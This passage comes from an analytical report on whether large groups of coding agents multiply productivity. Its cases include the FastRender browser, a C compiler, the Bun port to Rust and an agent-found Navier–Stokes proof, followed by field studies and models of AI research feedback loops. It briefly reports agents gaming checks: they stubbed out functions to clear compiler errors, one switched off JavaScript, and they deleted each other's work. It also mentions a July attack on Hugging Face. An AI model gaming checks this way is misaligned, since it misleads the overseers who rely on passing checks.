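With this arrangement, agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser called FastRender in about a week. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, around 300 on each machine, and that nobody could steer them during a run, only stop them. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, found that Wikipedia and CNN were usable in the browser, though a little slow to load. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, didn't work yet, and one agent had switched it off. Agents had also used existing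 software for some jobs they should perhaps have done themselves, such as arranging the boxes on a page.

Lin used FastRender to study how the agents worked together and never meant it for real use. He let them introduce small errors because requiring every change to be perfect would have forced them to wait for one another. He says the error rate stayed stable and the errors didn't pile up. Allowing errors was sensible for research, but a company would have to remove them before releasing the program.

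Lin reports trillions of tokens. At $2 per million, roughly the average price in the Bun port, each trillion would cost about $2 million.

Two other Cursor projects were closer to ordinary software work. In one, agents spent over three weeks replacing the framework behind part of Cursor's own program, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the early automatic checks but still needed careful review. In the other, a single long-running agent made video rendering 25 times faster in a product that Cursor was about to release. When Lin wrote, this was the only one of the three projects whose code Cursor had merged for production.

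Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a simpler system to build a compiler for the programming language C. His 16 agents had no orchestrator and didn't message each other. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that an agent claimed a task by creating a small text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. This probably worked better than Cursor's locks because the agents didn't all have to wait for one file.

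At first, hundreds of tests were failing, so each agent could work on a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then worked, the bug wasn't in the selected files. If it failed, recompiling some of those files with GCC could narrow the search. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files.

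This is the best example in these projects of a sudden gain from coordination. Work that had been serial could now be done in parallel, which can produce a jump under Amdahl's law, while the model and the number of agents stayed the same. However, a person had to think of the method, which relied on another compiler that already did the job.

The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of code. It can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99 per cent of most compiler test suites. But the programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all optimisations switched off, and it uses GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Near the end of the project, new features and fixes kept breaking old ones. Willison's post *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) summarises an outside review of the code by Chris Lattner, whose work includes the Clang compiler, and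 describes him as generally impressed.

The bill of just under $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's own time. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the software around the agents, and he stepped in when the project stalled. The agents therefore had some human help, as InfoQ acknowledges in the title of *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026).

### Translating Bun in 11 days

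Lattner concluded that AI is taking over the work of rewriting and translating existing programs. Three months later, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, tried this on a much larger scale. Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner discloses that he was testing his employer's model.

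Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448 files. Within about two minutes, the agents were hiding and deleting one another's unsaved changes. He banned the commands responsible and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the program.

He organised the work as about 50 workflows, or repeated sequences of steps for the agents. In a typical one, an agent translated a file, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. This method takes little extra work and makes copies of one model less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. It caught several serious memory errors.

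The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked at first. The agents spent most of the remaining time on about 16,000 compiler errors and then on failing tests. They removed some compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. He merged the new version on 14 May 2026, after it passed the full test suite on all six platforms. The suite makes more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

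Of the five cases, Bun provides the strongest evidence of finished output. Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found convincing signs of that version in his own installation. The Rust version was 2 to 5 per cent faster than the old one in Sumner's tests, and it fixes 128 bugs. It also introduced 19 known faults, since corrected, mostly where code looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently.

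The 11 days don't include all the work needed for a release, though. On 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the Rust version of Bun was still available to the public only as a preview, and the team had done 11 rounds of security review in the meantime.

### What the port saved

Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand. To convert this into hours and dollars, we assume that an engineer works 1,800 hours a year and costs $150 an hour, including overheads, and that Sumner supervised the agents for 12 hours on each of the 11 days. The computing cost is his figure of $165,000, at the prices Anthropic charges its customers.

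The second row of the table adds 480 hours of work after the merge (three engineers at 20 hours a week for eight weeks). This deliberately overstates the extra work, because a port by hand would have needed some of it too. The third row also assumes that Sumner's guess was double the true figure.

| Assumptions | Hours by hand | Hours with agents | Ratio | Cost by hand | Cost with agents | Ratio |
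|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner's guess, up to the merge | 5,400 | 132 | 41 | $810,000 | $184,800 | 4.4 |
| With 480 hours of later work | 5,400 | 612 | 8.8 | $810,000 | $256,800 | 3.2 |
| And half as much work by hand | 2,700 | 612 | 4.4 | $405,000 | $256,800 | 1.6 |

Output per human hour rises fourfold to fortyfold, while output per dollar rises much less. Only the first row passes the tenfold threshold for an explosion in software productivity, and it covers one unusually suitable project, whereas the threshold applies to software development as a whole.

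Sumner says the team would never have done the port by hand. They couldn't go a year without new features or security fixes, so they would realistically have kept fixing the old bugs one at a time. The gain was therefore a better program that wouldn't otherwise exist, rather than a saving of $810,000. The program's value is harder to estimate, and might be more or less than the cost of the labour needed to port it by hand.

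As a rough estimate, a single agent working at the same speed would have needed up to 704 days, or almost two years, to do what 64 agents did in 11 days, for about the same computing cost. By then the old program would have changed a great deal. Although the translation depended on the model's skill, using many agents made it fast enough to be worth doing.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the proof is for the forced version of the problem,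 in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI, the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. People chose the problem and assigned some groups to try to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to try to prove that it can break down.

According to other OpenAI figures that Willison quotes, the agents found the proof after about 88 hours, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, or an average of 270 messages per agent if there were 10,000 agents throughout. The agents must therefore have done most of their work separately, which isn't surprising in a group with about 50 million possible pairs.

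OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the about 300 billion tokens written for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, of which $6.5 million would be for Navier–Stokes. The real cost could be quite different, since OpenAI used an unreleased model. Noam Brown of OpenAI called it a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, but added that such costs tend to fall.

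As of September 2026, the proof has passed a computer check but not a full human one. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Scientific American, this all but guarantees that the proof is correct. Quanta Magazine reports that the check has given mathematicians confidence, but still treats the result as subject to further scrutiny. The paper is 166 pages long, and the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side". The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

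The 88 hours also leave out earlier human research. The mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a promising approach, and about a year before the announcement Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, took it up with the help of language models. By 15 August, Scientific American reports, they had used it to show that the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. This was a key step towards the solution. OpenAI took the same broad approach and began after hearing rumours of the pair's work, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI knew about their method when it started, which OpenAI denies.

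OpenAI also used a model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so the size of the group may not fully explain the proof. Brown, who discussed multi-agent training on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that September, credits coordination among agents with less than 10 per cent of recent frontier breakthroughs. His rough estimate isn't specifically about Navier–Stokes, but it deserves some weight because he works on multi-agent systems and has reason to promote them.

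The agents' ability to cooperate comes partly from training. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. In the July attack on Hugging Face, which the testing organisation METR investigated in August 2026, agents divided the work among themselves without being told to.

### What the successful projects share

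All these projects except Gas Town began with a precise description of the finished work, had some automatic way to check it, and could be split into parts.

| Project | Description of the goal | Automatic check | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Published web standards | Rust compiler, reference images of pages | Features of a web page |
| C compiler | The C language and GCC | Test suites, comparison with GCC | Failing tests, then files of the kernel |
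| Bun | The old program | Rust compiler, over a million checks | 1,448 files |
| Navier–Stokes | The published problem | Lean, once the proof existed | Versions of the problem |

The results seem to have been more useful where the checks were better. Bun's test suite covered nearly everything its users cared about, and the port is in use. The compiler's tests mostly checked whether programs ran correctly, and the programs it compiles do run correctly, but slowly. The browser's agents compared their pages with reference images, and the browser can display pages but not run the code in them. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that agents can do a great deal of work that a machine can check and much less of other work.

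These checks relied heavily on earlier human work. Bun's test suite had grown with the program since 2021. Carlini wrote his comparison with GCC during the project, but GCC is decades old. Counting the hours spent on that work would make the projects look less productive, although a good test suite can be reused for many projects.

A company designing a new product has no old version to compare it with, and often doesn't know exactly what it wants. Porting and replacing old programs could therefore become many times more productive quite suddenly, while the rest of software work improves more slowly. Even this would be a large gain because there are a lot of old programs, but a company only needs to translate each of them once.

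### Missing comparisons and missing failures

Nobody repeated the Bun translation with one agent or five on the same budget. Without such a comparison, a project can show that a large group can do a task, but not that the group needed to be large. Equal-compute experiments make this comparison, but on much smaller tasks.

Failures also tend to go unreported. Suppose ten companies each spend $165,000 on a port like Bun's, and only one succeeds and writes about it. Readers would see a cost of $165,000, but the cost per success would be $1.65 million, twice the estimate for doing the work by hand. Nobody knows the actual failure rate. All five reports come from people or companies with an interest in the tools' success, though Carlini and Lin describe their difficulties in some detail.

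The Navier–Stokes project is one of the few cases where the failed attempts are also known. OpenAI tried all six Millennium problems that were still open and a few others, and announced a solution to one of the six. More than half of the tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes.

Most importantly, the projects used new models as well as large groups of agents. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI used a model unavailable outside the company. Naam, who thinks adding agents increases speed much more than intelligence, could accept all these results and still credit the models for the hardest parts.

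Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same compiler project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux. He doesn't compare different numbers of agents, so these results can't show how much working as a group helped. They do show that a single model release can turn a failing project into a working one. Someone who saw only the group's results might easily have mistaken that improvement for a coordination threshold.

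## Studies of developers and firms that use coding agents

The large agent projects described so far had no comparison group. Studies of ordinary software developers usually have one, so they can estimate how much more people produce with coding agents than without them. Very few of these studies compare people who run several agents with people who run one, which is the comparison needed to test the claim about multi-agent systems.

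### Randomised trials

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers. They chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed it made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. In August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common, METR started a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase), and by 4 per cent for the new recruits (from a 15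 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. An 18 per cent cut would let a developer finish about 22 per cent more tasks in the same time, and even a 38 per cent cut would allow only about 60 per cent more.

METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

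For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to an hour each, which saves 9 hours out of 40, or about 22 per cent. If the developer submits only the seven to the trial, the trial will show no effect.

Participants who ran several agents also found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they often did something unrelated while an agent worked. The trial assigned AI use task by task, which suits people who finish one task before starting the next. If an agent takes an hour over a task and the developer completes two others in the meantime, the benefit is in the day's total output, and a comparison of time per task can easily miss it.

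METR is therefore changing the design. Its options include shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks for all participants, and assigning each developer to use AI for all their work or none of it. The last option would let developers who are assigned AI organise a whole day around their agents. But developers who dislike working without AI would be even less willing to join, and METR would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

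Trials with other kinds of tasks have had better results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in earlier experiments completed isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI. These tasks required little knowledge of an existing program, whereas METR's first participants worked on large programs they already knew well.

### A company that tried to double its output

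A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit how much developers could spend on AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase.

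Some of that increase may have had other causes, such as pressure from the target. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. If adopters' output rose by 50 per cent while their colleagues' rose by 20 per cent, the researchers would attribute a gain of 25 per cent to AI (1.5 divided by 1.2).

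The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12 per cent came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up as the developer used it more. This estimate is quite uncertain. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual cutoff, though they probably attribute too little of the company-wide surge in early 2026 to AI. Higher output may also partly cause heavier AI use, since a productive developer has more work to give to AI.

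The increase was gradual. The company approached its target in the tenth month, and little changed at the announcement. The researchers looked for jumps when new models came out, but a made-up release date in August 2025 had as large an apparent effect as the real ones, so the data can't show whether any model caused a jump. If the raw increase of 2.09 times continued at the same pace for two years, output would reach about 3.7 times its starting level, well short of the tenfold rise that would count as an explosion in software productivity.

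Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet this target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They also produced more features and bug fixes, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month, about 4 per cent of the cost of an engineer who works 150 hours a month at $150 an hour.

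Code review changed much more. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose only from about 8 to 9 per developer per month. Nearly all the additional pull requests were either approved by a person without comment or went through with no human review.

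According to the theory of verification, human attention will limit output, but this company partly avoided that limit by requiring less human attention. Developers did not have to undo merged changes more often than before, which is encouraging for automated review. However, the frequency of such reversals is a crude measure of quality, because a program could slowly become harder to maintain for years without developers having to undo more changes.

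The company may also be unusually well suited to AI because many of its projects were new. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022. In older projects the gain was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. He and his colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

### From written code to software that people use

A merged pull request needs further work to become a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains at later stages. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Their study covers autocomplete, which suggests code as a person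 types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete a task on their own.

The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer records together, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
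| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the apparent gain in lines of code does not carry over to commits. Some of it was probably never real, because AI can use more lines than a person to do the same job. Developers also discard much of what agents write. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 sessions with coding agents, in which only 44 per cent of the agents' code survived into the final commits.

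The gain is only slightly smaller for pull requests than for commits, but it falls from 2.5 times for pull requests to 1.3 times for releases. Between a pull request and a release, people review the change, merge it with others, test the whole program and decide whether it is ready. Counting releases can miss improvements within each one, but if developers were finishing useful features 2.5 times as fast, many would presumably want to get them to users sooner.

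Autonomous agents are the most relevant to swarms, because a developer can start several and leave them to work. Adding them to the other tools raised the total gain in commits from 140 to 180 per cent. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent and interactive agents by 20 per cent, which together account for the total gain of about 30 per cent. So far, autonomous agents seem to have increased the amount of code without noticeably increasing releases.

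Demirer and colleagues explain this loss by estimating how easily AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, below the 0.5 used earlier for strong complements. If AI's output and human effort were equally important at some stage, a tenfold rise in AI's output would increase that stage's output by only 26 per cent, and an unlimited rise would add almost nothing more. More agents writing code would then help little unless agents also took over reviewing and releasing it. But the estimate treats commits and pull requests as real intermediate output. If AI has inflated those counts, the true elasticity could be higher.

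The last stage is getting people to use the software. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play, but it has changed little on SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users take time to discover them.

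AI may have added value even though usage is flat. People have limited time for apps, so they might use better ones without downloading more of them. The figures also leave out programs that companies write for themselves, and one of these can save many hours of work. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a large rise in the amount of software that the public wants.

### People who run several agents

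None of these results show what a developer gains by using several agents instead of one. No published field study seems to have randomly assigned people to use one agent or several. The available evidence comes from records of ordinary use, a very small analysis of transcripts, and a test of a tool for managing agents.

The records suggest that running many agents is still rare. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers 30 days of Claude Code use at companies. At their busiest moment, 84 per cent of users had one or two sessions running, and only 4.7 per cent had four or more. Just 6.1 per cent of all active time involved more than one session. (The data don't show the helpers that an agent may start within a session, so they miss some multi-agent work.)

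Users who had run at least four sessions at once made a median of 69.5 commits in the 30 days, while those who had never run more than one at once made a median of zero. This is very weak evidence about the benefit of extra agents, because the first group used Claude Code for a median of 32.5 hours and the second for 0.7 hours. The comparison is mostly between regular users and people who had barely tried the tool. Even the first group spent over 80 per cent of its time with a single session running.

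METR (2026) studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. It used a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken them without AI, and divided this by the time they actually spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven employees. Including helper agents, the employee with the highest ratio ran 2.7 agents at once on average (2.3 without helpers), while the others ran between 1.1 and 1.6.

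People who ran more agents saved more time, but the number of agents can't explain the whole difference. Even if output rose in proportion to the number of agents, going from 1.1 to 2.7 would raise it about 2.5 times, whereas the highest time saving was nearly nine times the lowest. The employees also differed in their tasks and in how well they used the tool.

The ratios are probably too high. METR counted a ten-minute period as work only if the person typed a message to Claude Code during it, so half an hour spent reading an agent's code might not count as work. This undercount could be largest for people who run several agents, because they have more to read. METR treats the ratios as soft upper bounds. It also notes that someone who codes four times as fast but spends half the day in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

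In *ParallelPilot*, Microsoft researchers Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how people manage several coding-agent sessions at once. They first interviewed 14 developers who often did so, most commonly with three sessions. The developers started extra sessions mainly to fill time they would otherwise spend waiting. One who ran five or six said he was nearly always answering an agent's questions or redirecting it. Several did not notice when an agent had stopped and needed help, or lost track of which session was doing what.

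The researchers then built a tool that plans the work, records what each agent does and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers tried two similar sets of six small tasks, one with the tool and one without. With the tool, they finished 63 per cent more tasks per minute, and the highest number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.3 to 3.3 on average. Developers could use several agents with or without the tool, so the experiment shows the value of better supervision, not of adding agents. It suggests that part of the effort of coordinating agents comes from poor tools and could fall quickly. But the sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the tool didn't make developers feel more in control of the agents' work.

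Direct comparisons between one agent and several come mainly from practitioners' claims. Long and colleagues cite a report that four agents completed projects in half the time it took to do the tasks one by one. Under Amdahl's law, this would mean that two thirds of the work could be done in parallel and that no number of agents could make it more than three times as fast. *The 4-Agent Ceiling*, a podcast from the software vendor Tessl, claims that even experienced engineers can't manage more than four agents at once. Simon Willison had expected no benefit from a second agent because he could hardly review the work of one, but The Pragmatic Engineer quotes him as gradually adopting parallel agents anyway.

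A second or third agent probably helps some developers by letting them use time they would have spent waiting. Beyond that, extra agents mostly wait for the developer's attention. Larger gains require agents that work longer without help or need less checking, and so far the field studies include hardly anyone who works with agents like that.

A better study would randomly assign each developer to use one agent in some weeks and as many as they liked in others. It would count all their working time, including reading, and check months later how much of the finished work was still in use. Comparing developers with themselves would keep most of the differences between enthusiasts and everyone else from affecting the results. However, developers who had built their routines around many agents might refuse to take part, as they did in METR's trial.

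### Biases in the measurements

People who adopt AI early tend to be unusual. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were producing nearly two standard deviations more than their coworkers before they started using AI. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have attributed that existing gap to AI. Comparing each developer's output before and after adoption avoids this mistake, but it can't rule out that someone adopts AI just as they start a busy project or decide to work harder.

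Counts of accepted changes are hard to interpret because changes are often accepted with little judgement. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI in a sample of open-source projects were closed without explicit review. LeadDev reports on an analysis of 25,264 pull requests from agents, which found that the same person reviewed and modified the code in 79 per cent of cases. If reviewers become less strict as the volume grows, the number of accepted changes can rise faster than the amount of good work.

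Human review of code seems to be declining in at least one important field. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that automated accounts running fleets of agents received far fewer still. They propose that independent auditors ask developers to explain selected pieces of work. Such audits could also improve productivity studies, since code that nobody responsible for it understands may later take many hours to repair.

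Estimates of time saved have a different weakness, because people use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped, as with the Bun port. In a small sample of one METR employee's work, such tasks made up about 47 per cent of the time the work was estimated to take without AI. For the same reason, Epoch AI treats its estimates of the time engineers save with Codex as upper bounds. Similarly, Kwa (2026) points out that Anthropic merging eight times as much code doesn't mean it is doing eight times as much research.

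Developers' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. Participants in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down on familiar work. Someone using five agents would find this harder to judge, because several tasks are always in progress and it is difficult to imagine how the same week would have gone without the agents.

Withheld tasks make the gains in METR's second trial look too small, while low-value tasks and lenient reviews make other estimates look too large. The studies suggest that coding agents now make many developers more productive, by anywhere from a few per cent to about 100 per cent, depending on the work and the measure used.

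### Whether the studies are already out of date

Supporters of the claim can reply, with good reason, that tools and habits change faster than researchers can publish. METR's first trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed developers down, but a year later METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had during the trial. A study by He and colleagues found that the gain was still growing after nine months of use, so a study lasting a few weeks would have missed most of it. Their data end in April 2026, before the release of some much stronger models.

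New tools could also weaken the limits these studies found. Automated review has already allowed one company to merge far more changes than its staff could examine closely, and the experiment by Long and colleagues suggests that better software can help people supervise more agents. An agent that could reliably test and release its own work would affect the stages where most of the gain is now lost.

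But the reply is only a reason why the data might miss a large gain, not evidence that there is one. Better tools have so far increased the amount of code much more than the number of releases, and further improvements in writing code may do the same. Developers themselves also expect fairly modest, steady growth. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These are guesses by people who tend to overestimate.

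A tenfold gain would also be much easier to detect than the effects in these studies. A company that achieved it could release in a month what used to take most of a year, and if such gains were common, researchers would notice them even without a perfect control group. They could still miss gains confined to a few teams running very large groups of agents, since hardly anyone in these studies worked that way. The results are therefore evidence against a broad explosion in software productivity up to early 2026, but they can't show what would happen if ordinary developers began to run groups of agents that large.

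## Measurements of AI research done by AI

AI laboratories already run very large numbers of agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If large numbers of agents can multiply output, the laboratories should be among the first to notice. A gain in their output could also strengthen the feedback loop in AI research.

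InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes a paper on this feedback loop by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. They argue that fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models. Years of progress might then, they argue, take months or less. They also think limited hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of automating all of the research could prevent this speedup.

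### The research equation

Economists usually study this loop with an equation adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If training a model of a given ability takes a third of the computing it took a year ago, A has tripled. Then

growth rate of A = c × E^L × A^(−B)

where E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent B measures how much harder improvements get as the easy ones run out. With B = 0.6 and no change in effort, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a third.

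The exponent L measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. At L = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. L is normally below 1, because people working at the same time try the same ideas or wait for each other's results. At L = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. Going from a few thousand researchers to a few million is a thousandfold increase, which would speed up progress about 16 times at L = 0.4 and 250 times at L = 0.8.

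Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many equally good agents, so E grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(L − B)

If L/B is greater than 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If it is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, growth slows down.

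The table shows how long each tenfold gain in efficiency would take if B were 0.6 and A were initially tripling every year.

| L | L/B | First tenfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

In the last row, efficiency theoretically becomes infinite after about four and a half years. Agents that share results and avoid repeating each other's work have a higher L, so coordination could determine whether research accelerates or slows down. This is probably the best theoretical argument that multi-agent systems in particular could cause an explosion in productivity.

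Even so, crossing the threshold wouldn't cause a sudden jump in productivity. Raising L from 0.59 to 0.61 changes the long-run outcome completely, but the first tenfold gain takes about 2.1 years either way. If Toby Ord's early estimates of L for present-day groups of agents (0.48 to 0.68) applied to research and B were 0.6, L/B would be between 0.8 and 1.1, a range that includes both outcomes.

### Estimating L/B

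L and B are hard to measure separately, but past growth gives an estimate of their ratio. If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra effort each year must exactly offset the rising difficulty. L times the growth rate of effort then equals B times the growth rate of efficiency, so L/B is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They take efficiency to have tripled every year and estimate that research effort did too, since staff at the leading laboratories and the supply of chips both grew at about that rate. L/B is then 1, the boundary between slowing down and speeding up.

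Both inputs are uncertain. Published estimates of the yearly improvement in efficiency range from 1.5 times for small models to 10 times when they include every stage of training. Effort may also have started to grow faster than threefold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but efficiency isn't, L/B is lower than estimated.

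The estimate also comes mostly from a period when people did the research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that agents' effort adds up the way people's does. L will be lower for agents than for people if a thousand copies of one model produce the same idea more often than a thousand people do, and higher if the copies share their findings better.

### How strong the loop is now

The simple equation assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. At present it doesn't, because much of the effort still comes from people and from the chips that run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks, to split the loop into two steps.

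In the first step of the loop, better software makes models more capable. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. In the second step, more capable models raise research effort. Nobody has measured this effect directly, but with L/B at 1, the loop would sustain itself if a gain of 0.065 points raised effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point.

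The paper then makes a rough comparison with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside the first version of Claude Code in February 2025. At that time there was no convincing evidence that AI sped up engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, a little over half of what the loop would need. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

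The survey answer is probably too high. Kwa instead estimated the gain from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and coding and the rest of the work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, an eightfold gain in code multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or 2.8. Other assumptions give between 2.3 and 2.9. The true gain would be lower if code has become wordier, and higher if AI also helps with work other than coding. Spread over the same 16 points, Kwa's range is 5 to 7 per cent per point.

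The threshold depends just as much on L/B. The table shows how it changes with the published estimates of progress in efficiency, assuming research effort triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | L/B | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, first stage of training) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (largest models, first stage of training) | 0.8 | 18% |
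| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

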